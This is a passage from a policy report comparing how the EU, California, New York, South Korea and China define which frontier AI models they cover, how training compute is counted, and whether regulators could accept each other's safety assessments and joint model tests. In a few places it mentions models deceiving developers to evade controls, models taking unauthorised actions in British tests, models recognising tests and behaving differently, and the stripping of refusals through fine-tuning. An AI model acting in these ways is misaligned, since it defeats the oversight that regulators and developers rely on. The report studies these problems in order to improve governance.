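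South Korea also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but adds two conditions. The model must use cutting-edge technology and be likely to have a widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights (Shin & Kim, *AI Basic Act Update*, 2026). When the law took effect in January 2026, the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met all three criteria (Jie, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, 2026). Outside estimates already put a few models above 10²⁶ FLOP, so the government either doubted those estimates or judged that these models failed at least one of the other conditions.

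The US has no threshold in federal law, only the NSA director's selection of models by their cyber capability. If Congress passed the bipartisan House draft, its override of state laws could suspend California's and New York's thresholds. Even without an override, a federal definition could change the one in California's SB 53, which requires the officials who review its definitions to follow a federal one where doing so fits the law's purposes.

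China's main trigger is service to the public, not computation, so its rules cover a small model with a large audience but not a giant one that a company uses only internally. California does regulate internal use, requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use. Whether the EU covers internal use is open to argument, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market.

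### How to count training computation

Three hypothetical models show how the counting works. A small company built Alder with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a large developer built Birch with 2 × 10²⁶. A start-up used only 8 × 10²⁴ to build Cedar, a smaller model trained partly on text generated by Birch, a method called distillation. Cedar is nearly as capable as Birch.

The Commission's guidelines offer two methods of estimating computation. For many language models, the total is roughly

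C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training. If Alder has 250 billion parameters and its developer used 20 trillion tokens, C is 6 × 2.5 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The other method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. With 20,000 chips that peak at 989 trillion operations a second and achieve half of that, Alder's training would take about 35 days.

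Developers must add up all the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). They must also count the computation used to generate synthetic training text, including text they discarded, unless the synthetic text is publicly accessible. They can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model from which they distilled a smaller one.

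Cedar's total depends heavily on these rules. Suppose Cedar has 50 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Birch, which has a trillion parameters, generated a trillion of those tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brings Cedar's total to 8 × 10²⁴. Birch's own training doesn't count, although it would put Cedar above every threshold. If Birch had generated ten times as much text and the start-up had discarded all but the trillion tokens it used, Cedar's total would be 2.6 × 10²⁵, well over the EU threshold. But if the start-up published all of the text, none of the compute used to generate it would count.

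The guidelines also accept estimates within 30%. A developer could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 1.04 × 10²⁵. An authority should therefore ask how the developer made its estimate if the model is close to the threshold.

SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and "other material modifications", but doesn't mention synthetic data. A model could therefore exceed 10²⁶ operations by the EU's method but not by a narrow reading of California's. Even if the two regimes agreed on a threshold, they could disagree about which models it covered unless they also agreed on how to count.

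Under EU rules, a company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider, with legal duties of its own, only if its changes use more than a third of the original training computation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For Birch, a third is 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice what Alder's entire training took. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes that if the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a twentieth of the limit for Birch. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than either limit, so the rules wouldn't cover whoever made the uncensored versions of Llama 3 that CopyCop probably uses.

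SB 53 covers developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computation to pass its threshold. This seems to exclude companies that only fine-tune someone else's model, but the law firm Cooley advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether they are covered.

Training thresholds do not count the computation a model uses when it answers. Cedar's total therefore stays at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP even if it can solve hard problems only by working on each for an hour. A tester who allows it a minute may miss this capability. The EU counts the extra computation only if the developer later trains the model on those long answers and keeps them private.

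### Who covers the three models

The table assumes that each developer offers its model to the public in all the places listed.

| Regime | Alder: 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, small revenue | Birch: 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, large developer | Cedar: 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Systemic-risk duties, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Systemic-risk duties | Basic duties; systemic-risk duties only if the Commission designates it |
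| California | No | Yes, in full | No |
| New York, from 2027 | No | Yes, in full | No |
| South Korea, safety duties | No | Only if it meets the other two conditions | No |
| US federal framework, voluntary | Only if the NSA director selects it | Only if the NSA director selects it | Only if the NSA director selects it |
| China, rules on public services | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gap | The EU threshold is a tenth of the others | The same number comes with different conditions | High capability needs little training computation |

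Suppose someone uses Alder to try to make a biological weapon. The EU can demand Alder's test results, but California can't, because SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below its threshold. Even if training Alder had taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, its developer wouldn't have to publish a safety framework, because the developer's revenue is too small.

Birch's gap is narrower but easier to miss. A Californian official who sees the 10²⁶ threshold in the Korean decree may assume that the Korean ministry has a risk assessment of Birch, when the ministry may have decided that the law doesn't cover Birch.

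Methodical regulators worry most about Cedar's gap, since a model close to the frontier can avoid every automatic safety trigger in the table. China's rules cover Cedar, but they mainly control content. New York's original law, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. Cedar would have cost about $9 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. But the act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation in total, so the clause would have worked only against large companies that distilled models, and not against the start-up that developed Cedar.

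### Definitions that change the outcome

California defines an "artificial intelligence model" in nearly the same words that the OECD and the EU use for an "AI system", but in the EU a system is a finished product, such as a chatbot, and a model is a component of it. If a company adds tools to Birch and sells the result as hiring software, it has a high-risk system under EU law but probably no duties under SB 53, because it did not train a model. A crosswalk that paired the two definitions by their wording would wrongly suggest that regulators in both places had records on the product.

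South Korea defines AI as an electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and decision-making, according to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The EU's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. A loan-screening program that applies only rules written by bank staff could therefore count as AI in South Korea but not in the EU. This difference matters little for frontier models, but it could easily distort the total if the two governments counted complaints about AI lending together.

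California and New York define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's original threshold was 100 people. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This definition would not cover a model whose bad medical advice killed 200 people in separate conversations, or election disinformation of the kind that CopyCop spreads in Moldova. The EU's definition of systemic risk could cover both, because it has no minimum number of victims and includes harm to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A developer's Californian risk summary may therefore leave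 out much of what the EU needs.

Definitions of incidents differ too. Under the AI Act, a serious incident must lead to actual harm, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights. California's "critical safety incident" includes one case that requires no injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. But the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The 19 unauthorised actions that two models took during British tests in July 2026 could fall outside both definitions, since they apparently injured nobody and targeted outsiders rather than the developers. A shared incident channel limited to these definitions could miss informative episodes like this one.

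### Ways to agree on scope

A common threshold would close Alder's gap and wouldn't need a treaty. The Commission can change the EU's figure through a delegated act, without reopening the AI Act. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, taking international thresholds into account. The legislature would have to adopt those updates. *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) recommends that governments set standards for definitions and measurement early, and warns that different approaches are becoming entrenched.

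The two sides might agree on the higher number, but if everyone adopted 10²⁶, no automatic trigger would cover Alder. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise the EU's threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models looked set to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Kim and Omar (2025) object more broadly in *통합적 접근의 명암* that compute thresholds and similar reporting duties in Korea's law add paperwork rather than accountability.

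Regimes could solve much of this by separating notification from the more expensive duties. They could agree that every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP files a short notice, adopt a common method of counting, and let each country decide where its expensive duties begin. Alder's small developer would still have one form to fill in, but each authority would learn from it that the model exists and whom to ask about it.

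Capability-based triggers would deal better with Cedar. But nobody can measure a capability until the model exists, and the result depends on the tests and on how long the model may work on each problem. Developers need to know before then whether they must comply, and SB 53 tells reviewers to favour simple, predictable definitions that outsiders can verify. Rules can combine the two triggers by using a computation threshold to bring in most models before training, then using tests to release a weak model or add a strong one. The EU's rules already provide for this, but the AI Office's 36 evaluators can't look for every model like Cedar, so they would need leads from other countries' testers. The NSA probably has some, but its tests are classified.

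A shared list of covered models would be easier to set up. New York's regulator must publish the names of large developers that file disclosure statements, and the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models. A joint list could show which regimes cover each model and which office holds its documents. Governments may resist listing their own companies' models if listing has legal consequences elsewhere, and developers won't want rivals to read about unreleased models. The list would therefore work better as a directory that creates no duties, with a confidential part for unreleased models. It should include models that only one regime covers, because an authority can still benefit from a warning about a model it has no power to investigate.

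Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI systems come with standard, machine-readable files that describe risk by recording bias tests, energy use and data sources. Their precedent is the software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components that spread in the US through government purchasing rules. A distilled model's file would link to the larger model's file. They intend this link for tracing energy use, but a regulator could also use it to see that Cedar descends from Birch. The format would also need fields for training computation, the method of counting it and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

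Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that large companies can capture such standards and that compliance can cost small companies too much. They propose an open, modular format, with free reference software and support for countries and companies with few resources. These measures would lower the cost of compliance, but they wouldn't make developers report honestly. If the start-up used Birch's outputs without permission, it has a strong incentive to leave the link blank, and a regulator would have to test Cedar to find out what it can do.

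## Accepting another country's safety assessment

Birch, the hypothetical model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, falls under both the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and its developer would like to do most of the compliance work only once. Governments can allow this through mutual recognition of assessments, or one government can find the other's rules equivalent to its own. The EU and California are about the hardest pair for either approach. EU law requires the developer to assess the model and lets the AI Office check the assessment. California mainly requires the developer to publish what it does about catastrophic risk and to follow the practices it published.

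Officials who want their country to accept another's safety assessments have to match the two countries' requirements, compare the evidence, check that the assessors are competent, agree on audits and complaints, and set terms for withdrawing. Most of the difficulty is in the first three steps.

### Matching the requirements

For the EU, the comparison uses the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which describes how developers can meet the Act's duties for systemic-risk models. For California, it uses the framework and reports that SB 53 requires, as set out in the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The last column shows how far SB 53 meets the code's standard.

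| Item | EU code | SB 53 | SB 53 against the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write it, follow it and send it to the AI Office unredacted | Write it, follow it and publish it | Matches |
| Risks covered | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and others the developer identifies | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes without human oversight | Weaker |
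| Risk thresholds | Measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached | Developer describes the thresholds it uses | Weaker |
| Quality of tests | State-of-the-art and reproducible, with as much effort as likely misusers would make | No standard | Missing |
| Decision to release | Only if the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | Developer reviews its assessments when deciding | Weaker |
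| Safeguards | Robust against attempts to bypass or remove them | Developer describes how it applies them | Weaker |
| Security of model weights | A defined minimum attacker and a list of measures | Developer describes its practices | Weaker |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | Developer describes and discloses its use of them | Weaker |
| Report on each model | Full results and samples to the AI Office | Published summary | Weaker |
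| Monitoring after release | Required, including access for outside evaluators | No general duty | Missing |
| Internal responsibilities | Allocated across levels of management | Developer describes its governance | Weaker |
| Review of the framework | At least every 12 months | At least once a year | Matches |
| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Mixed |
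| Risks from internal use | Covered in the framework and model report | Also a summary to the state every three months | Stronger |
| Publication | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The framework and a report on each model, with redactions | Stronger |

SB 53 is weaker than the code or has no provision on ten of the fifteen items, mostly because the code defines adequate measures while SB 53 requires developers to describe their own. On security, for example, the code calls for protection against a group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. A developer could comply with SB 53 by describing much weaker protection in its Californian framework and then providing it.

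The difference in risks is also larger than the table shows. If a criminal directs Birch through a cyberattack step by step, the attack falls outside SB 53's definition because a human is in charge, but the code's cyber risk includes making such attackers more capable.

CSIS compared nine frameworks, including these two, and found four duties in all of them: a written safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The frameworks share these broad duties but differ in what each one requires. A crosswalk that compared only the duties would treat the code's state-of-the-art evaluations as equivalent to whatever assessment a Californian developer chose to describe.

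However, a weaker law doesn't always produce a weaker document. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, so one that copies the code's commitments into its framework makes them enforceable there too. METR, which evaluates frontier models, shows how to write one document for both laws in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The draft takes most of its structure from the code, adds a section on internal-use reports for SB 53, and marks which clause comes from which law. METR warns that the draft may not fully comply and doesn't consider it state-of-the-art. Even so, the AI Office would learn more by comparing Birch's framework with the code than by comparing the two laws.

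### Comparing the evidence

A developer that has signed the code must normally give the AI Office a report on Birch by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. The report contains the results of all relevant evaluations, a description of how testers ran and scored them, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each. The AI Office can ask for more samples. It also receives any available reports from outside evaluators and an explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable.

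Suppose the summary published for California says that Birch did not reach the developer's threshold for biological risk. To accept that conclusion, the AI Office would need to know where the threshold was, how long the testers worked, and whether they tried a version of Birch without its refusals. SB 53 doesn't require the summary to include any of this, and the developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes.

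A developer can more easily reuse EU evidence in California. SB 53 lets developers publish the required information inside a larger document, so a public version of Birch's EU report could also serve as its California report. Birch would add a few items, such as supported languages and a way for the public to contact it. It would still have to send California the quarterly summaries on internal use, and it would probably have to publish more than the EU code requires.

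Neither law requires the developer to repeat a test it ran to comply with the other. If Birch's biological tests satisfy the code, California has no testing standard for them to meet. Recognition is therefore less useful here than in industries where two governments require different tests of the same product. It would save some paperwork for a developer that already follows the code and a lot of testing for one that doesn't.

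### Finding a competent assessor

Recognition usually means trusting a particular body, and California has no obvious body to trust. Its Office of Emergency Services receives reports and its attorney general can sue, but SB 53 gives neither the job of testing models. According to CSIS, legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require outside evaluators, then removed the requirement before the final vote. A similar requirement was also removed from New York's RAISE Act. Outside evaluators were disputed in the EU too, and the code excuses a developer from using them if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if an early search finds nobody qualified.

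Illinois will come closer from 1 January 2028, when its SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report (METR, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, but not whether its models are safe. The AI Office could therefore reasonably use such an audit as evidence that a company keeps its commitments, something the code otherwise asks the company to assess for itself, but not in place of an evaluation of Birch.

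Public institutes are better placed to supply evaluations. The code defines an independent evaluator as one that doesn't depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. It also calls for relevant expertise, information security and a promise to protect confidential information. The definition doesn't exclude a foreign government's institute. If Britain's AI Security Institute or the American CAISI tested Birch thoroughly enough, the developer could probably count the work as its outside evaluation and attach the report, without an agreement between governments. CAISI has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS. But the institute that did the testing would have to let the developer share its report abroad, and the code allows redactions that national security law requires.

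The EU also needs expert staff of its own to judge foreign assessors. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, citing Britain's success in recruiting from leading AI companies. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, which is few enough for a modest team to know each company's methods well.

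### What the two laws allow

Article 39 of the AI Act allows assessment bodies from a country that has an agreement with the EU to do the work of notified bodies, the organisations that member states designate to check high-risk AI systems. The foreign bodies must meet the same requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Article 39 could one day let an American laboratory assess a face-recognition system, but it can't help Birch, because notified bodies have no role in the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Even for high-risk systems, most providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, and outside bodies mainly handle biometric systems and products such as medical devices.

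Article 40 of the EU AI Act presumes that a developer following a harmonised standard meets the requirements the standard covers, wherever the developer is based and without any agreement between governments. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission then cites them in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies to general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. However, the overdue standards that the Commission has requested concern high-risk systems, and the first draft to reach public enquiry, on quality management, did so only in October 2025. Developers of frontier models will probably wait years for a harmonised standard that covers them.

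An international standard could still connect the two regimes eventually. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates international standards, and under the code, signatories may be able to rely on such standards where they cover its provisions. If ISO wrote a good standard for assessing frontier models, and the European standards bodies adopted it as a harmonised one, the same assessment would count in both the EU and California without either government having to recognise the other's law.

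ISO/IEC 42001 is not that standard, although companies sometimes present it as proof of responsible AI. Published in December 2023, it sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI work. The organisation has to assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An accredited body can certify that it does so, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate doesn't show that a particular model is safe. The standard doesn't set a limit for dangerous capabilities or specify how hard testers must try to find them, so two certified companies could accept very different levels of risk. Certification also doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. For Birch, the certificate would be useful evidence on internal responsibilities and the regular review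 of procedures, but on very little else in the table.

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the Commission assesses the "alternative adequate means of compliance" of developers that don't sign the code. Birch's developer could submit its Californian framework together with the test results and security details that SB 53 doesn't require. This is the most practical option available now, but the Commission would be accepting one developer's evidence without making any finding about Californian law. It could hardly treat a Californian framework alone as proof of compliance, since even following the EU's own code isn't conclusive evidence.

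California's SB 53 includes an equivalence clause, but only for reporting critical safety incidents. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal text instead. Once it does, breaking the federal text violates SB 53, so California can make voluntary federal guidance enforceable against any company that chooses to follow it. The office must revoke the designation if the federal text no longer meets the conditions.

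The clause is well designed, but it doesn't cover safety frameworks or foreign law. In September 2026, six companies signed the Joint Commitment, which Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts with the EU's approach. The commitment wouldn't qualify either, because it is a promise by companies. The legislature would have to amend SB 53 to accept an EU model report in place of a Californian framework.

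California also can't sign a mutual recognition treaty, because the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties. But it can make looser arrangements. It linked its carbon market with Quebec's in 2014, and a federal judge rejected the Trump administration's claim that this was an unlawful treaty. Similarly, the EU and California could each adopt their own decision and use a memorandum to explain how their officials will work together.

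### Cars

Governments have already faced differences between national safety assessment systems in car regulation. In Europe, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal safety agency tests some of them afterwards and can order recalls.

A 1958 UN agreement on vehicle regulations takes the first approach. Countries choose which of its technical regulations to apply, and those that apply the same regulation must accept each other's approvals. A mark on the part shows which country approved it. If another country finds that products don't match the approved type, it informs the approving authority, which must get the fault corrected. The agreement has lasted because countries test against the same text and can stay out of any regulation they dislike. Japan and the EU joined in 1998, but the US has never joined.

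A second UN agreement, concluded in 1998, brought in the US by dropping the requirement that members recognize each other's approvals. Its members write global technical regulations by consensus, and a country that votes for one must put it through its own lawmaking process but doesn't have to adopt it. Each country keeps its own method of checking compliance. The members have agreed on more than 20 regulations, beginning with door locks in 2004, but European approval still doesn't allow a car to be sold in the US. In August 2025 the EU and the US announced that they intended to accept each other's car standards.

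The 1998 agreement is the better model for the EU and California because it lets regimes share a test without sharing an approval system. But AI doesn't yet meet the agreement's main condition. Engineers can specify the speed of a crash test and the forces on a dummy, while two competent teams may disagree about whether Birch can help build a weapon. Birch's developer may also change its safeguards every month, whereas a car type stays much the same after approval.

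### Electrical goods and medicines

The EU and the US signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 that covered six sectors and left each side's rules unchanged. In most sectors, laboratories on the exporting side would test goods against the importing side's rules, and the importing government would accept the results.

Accepting foreign assessments worked for telecommunications equipment and for electromagnetic compatibility, meaning whether devices interfere with each other. The regulators supported it, private laboratories already did much of the testing, and mistakes were seldom fatal. It stalled for electrical safety, where the American workplace safety agency wouldn't give up its own vetting of laboratories, and for medical devices. Trade negotiators had promised that the safety agencies would trust foreign assessors, but the agencies didn't trust them and would have been blamed for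 their mistakes.

The part on medicines failed at first but later recovered. It was supposed to let each side rely on the other's inspections of drug factories after a three-year transition, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hadn't found the European inspectorates equivalent by then. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspections. FDA staff then got to know the European inspectorates by observing audits of them. The FDA accepted them country by country, starting in 2017 and finishing in July 2019, 21 years after the agreement was signed.

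Model evaluation resembles these inspections, since both depend on the judgement of skilled staff and mistakes in either can kill people. California does not meet the main condition, because it has no inspectorate for the EU to observe. The AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute come much closer to meeting it. They could begin by sending staff to observe each other's evaluations, and check after a few models whether they reach the same conclusions. The political mood in Brussels favours this. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a POLITICO report that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations.

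### Personal data

The EU's arrangements for sending personal data to the US come closest to accepting a developer's own declaration. Under Safe Harbor, which the European Commission approved in 2000, American companies certified that they followed privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission could act against those that lied. The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020.

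In 2015 the court accepted self-certification in principle, but said that such a system is reliable only if someone can detect and punish violations in practice. The bigger problem was that American national security law took priority over the companies' promises. The court required protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, and the Commission hadn't shown that American law provided it. In 2020 the court found that American surveillance still went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no adequate way to challenge it. In September 2025 the EU's lower court rejected a challenge to a third arrangement, from 2023, and the challenger appealed.

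An EU finding that SB 53 is equivalent would have the first weakness, because California can punish a developer for breaking its own framework but has no testers to detect a breach. The second weakness could return if American agencies classified what they knew about Birch and the developer had to redact its report. A lawsuit would probably be harder to bring, because the EU's Charter gives individuals a right to data protection but not to a sound model evaluation. But the Commission shouldn't rely on that, and the two rulings suggest it should examine the other country's security law before it signs.

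### Nanomaterials

Faveri and colleagues describe a case in which countries needed common measurement methods before they could accept each other's assessments. The EU recommended a definition of nanomaterial in 2011 that depends mainly on whether at least half of a material's particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. Laboratories counted these particles in different ways, so companies and regulators couldn't classify materials consistently. The NanoDefine research project developed validated methods, written procedures and a software tool that guides users through the classification. Faveri and colleagues credit the project with making regulation clearer and spreading the use of common methods in the EU and beyond.

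The project succeeded partly because its members were working towards a single EU definition, and because better instruments can measure a particle's size. The EU and California have no shared definition of AI risk and no instrument to measure it. Still, it seems right to develop assessment methods before signing recognition agreements. Faveri and colleagues recommend mutual recognition agreements that would let AI audits and certificates count in several countries, but an agreement signed before the methods exist would resemble the medical device part of the 1998 deal.

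### Audits, complaints and a way out

Even after the two sides agree on what to accept, and from whom, the AI Office still needs to check some assessments itself. Suppose it accepts 20 foreign assessments in a year, 3 of which have serious flaws, and retests a random selection of the 20 models. If a retest always exposes a flaw, retesting 5 models gives a 60% chance of finding at least one bad assessment and saves three-quarters of the work of testing all 20. Retesting 10 raises the chance to 89% but saves only half the work. The AI Office could do better by choosing some models on the basis of complaints or surprising results, as long as it still chose others at random so that developers couldn't predict which models it would test.

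Complaints need a named recipient and a deadline. If the AI Office finds that Birch's safeguards fail, it should tell the body that assessed Birch, and that body should explain the difference or correct its assessment within, say, 30 days. Meanwhile, the AI Office must remain free to use its own powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. An agreement that made it ask a foreign authority first would weaken its current oversight.

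The terms for ending acceptance should cover foreseeable changes. The most likely is that Congress overrides SB 53, and any EU decision based on that law should then lapse automatically. The terms should also cover cases where an assessor loses its independence, assessment results repeatedly disagree, or either side significantly changes its rules. The Privacy Shield ruling took effect immediately and left thousands of companies searching for another legal basis for their data transfers. For AI, the EU could stop accepting new assessments at once but give developers of models already on sale a few months to file full EU reports, unless the AI Office had found a danger in the model itself.

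### The danger of importing the weaker standard

Critics of recognition argue that it makes the weaker regime's rules the standard in both places. If the EU accepted compliance with SB 53 in place of its own assessment, Birch's developer could drop every EU test that California doesn't require. Competitors would then have a reason to do the same, and fewer companies would follow the stricter rules, even though those rules hadn't changed. This would be cheaper than ordinary regulatory arbitrage because a developer wouldn't have to move.

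Weak assessors can do similar damage even when countries share the same rules. EU countries must accept each other's vehicle approvals, and manufacturers could choose which national authority to approach. Those authorities approved Volkswagen diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution during it. American regulators made the deception public in 2015. The EU kept mutual acceptance but added checks. Since September 2020, member states have had to test cars already on the market, and the Commission can run its own tests and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. AI evaluators similarly worry that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

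Defenders of recognition offer several safeguards. The accepting government can insist on its own requirements and recognise only the foreign assessor's competence, as in the 1998 agreement. It can accept the items that match and ask the developer for the rest. It can also retest at random and withdraw. The first safeguard answers the objection best, because a competent American evaluator who applies the EU code to Birch doesn't bring in any Californian standard. Asking for the missing items works too, but ten of the fifteen items are weak or missing, so the developer would be writing most of an EU report anyway. Random retests only limit the damage from a bad agreement.

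The objection therefore rules out a general finding that SB 53 is equivalent to the EU code, but regulators could still accept particular pieces of evidence. For Birch, the AI Office could accept an evaluation by a qualified American or British institute and, from 2028, an Illinois audit as evidence that the developer follows its framework. It should still require the full model report. California could let the developer publish an expanded version of that report as the transparency report California requires, while still requiring quarterly summaries on internal use. Existing laws allow all of this, and the developer would run its most expensive tests only once.

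## Testing models jointly

A country can rely on another's evaluation of Birch only if a second competent team would have reached much the same result, and that isn't certain even for simple tests. In autumn 2024, American, British and Singaporean government testers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same school maths problems. It got 96.4% right in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. After comparing code and logs, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to pick out the final answer. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

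### Why the same test gives different results

Prompts can matter more than the errors behind the maths scores. The same three teams asked Llama questions about short passages, including questions the passages didn't answer, and deliberately wrote their instructions differently. On a 100-point scale, the model scored 73.3 with basic British instructions and no examples, 77.5 with basic Singaporean instructions and four examples, and 82.7 when the American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and refined its prompts. None of these figures is wrong, but the American one is better evidence of what a determined user could get out of the model, so a regulator worried about misuse should prefer it.

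Results also depend on how many times a model attempts each task and how the attempts are scored. Suppose a model solves a hacking task on 20% of its tries. An institute that averages ten tries will report about 20%. One that counts the task as solved if any of the ten succeeds has an 89% chance of reporting success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 79 hacking tasks in which one model solved 49% of the tasks on some attempts but not on others, and a second model did the same on 57%.

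Their exercise also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. One model's average score fell by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures, while the other's hardly changed. The report's closing summary swaps the two models, so a tester who read only the summary would adjust the wrong one. Removing one of the agents' programming tools lowered success only slightly, because they found workarounds. But without the Python tool, token use rose about 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other, so an institute with a tight token limit might have seen far more failures.

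Faults in a test can also look like weaknesses in the model. One task told the agents to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. Another required a download that the test machine couldn't reach, and every attempt failed. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's.

Institutes often have a second language model grade the answers, since human graders are slow. In the 2025 exercise, one grading model disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. Two teams may also test different models without realising it, because a company can update a model without renaming it, or host it with its parameters stored less precisely to save memory, which may change its abilities.

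### The international network

The three teams that tested Llama were preparing for the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network's mission statement of 21 November (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) builds on a declaration that governments made at a summit in Seoul that May. China is not among the ten members, which are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

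In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlights the removal of "safety", which the UK and the US had already dropped from the names of their own institutes earlier that year. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US takes part to further technical practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian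 influence.

The narrower purpose probably makes it easier for all ten members to stay in the network. They can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability without agreeing on what level is unacceptable. That purpose also means nobody should expect the network to decide whether a model is safe to release.

### Three joint exercises

The network has published three exercises, all on models that were already available or that it doesn't name.

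| | Pilot | Languages | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October and November 2024 | First results in February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Main question | Do institutes get the same results from the same tests? | Do safeguards hold outside English, and can a model grade the answers? | How should institutes test AI agents? |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking |
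| Languages | 14 in one of the tests | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | The same, with Hindi instead of Cantonese and Malay, for fraud and data leaks |
| Who ran the models | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated one language each | Singapore, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia; France and South Korea ran variations |

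The pilot's main lesson was that institutes should agree on methods, and on how to report negative results, before they start testing. The pilot also found that Llama did much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the American team had given the model worked examples in English even when the question was in another language, so part of the gap may have come from the test.

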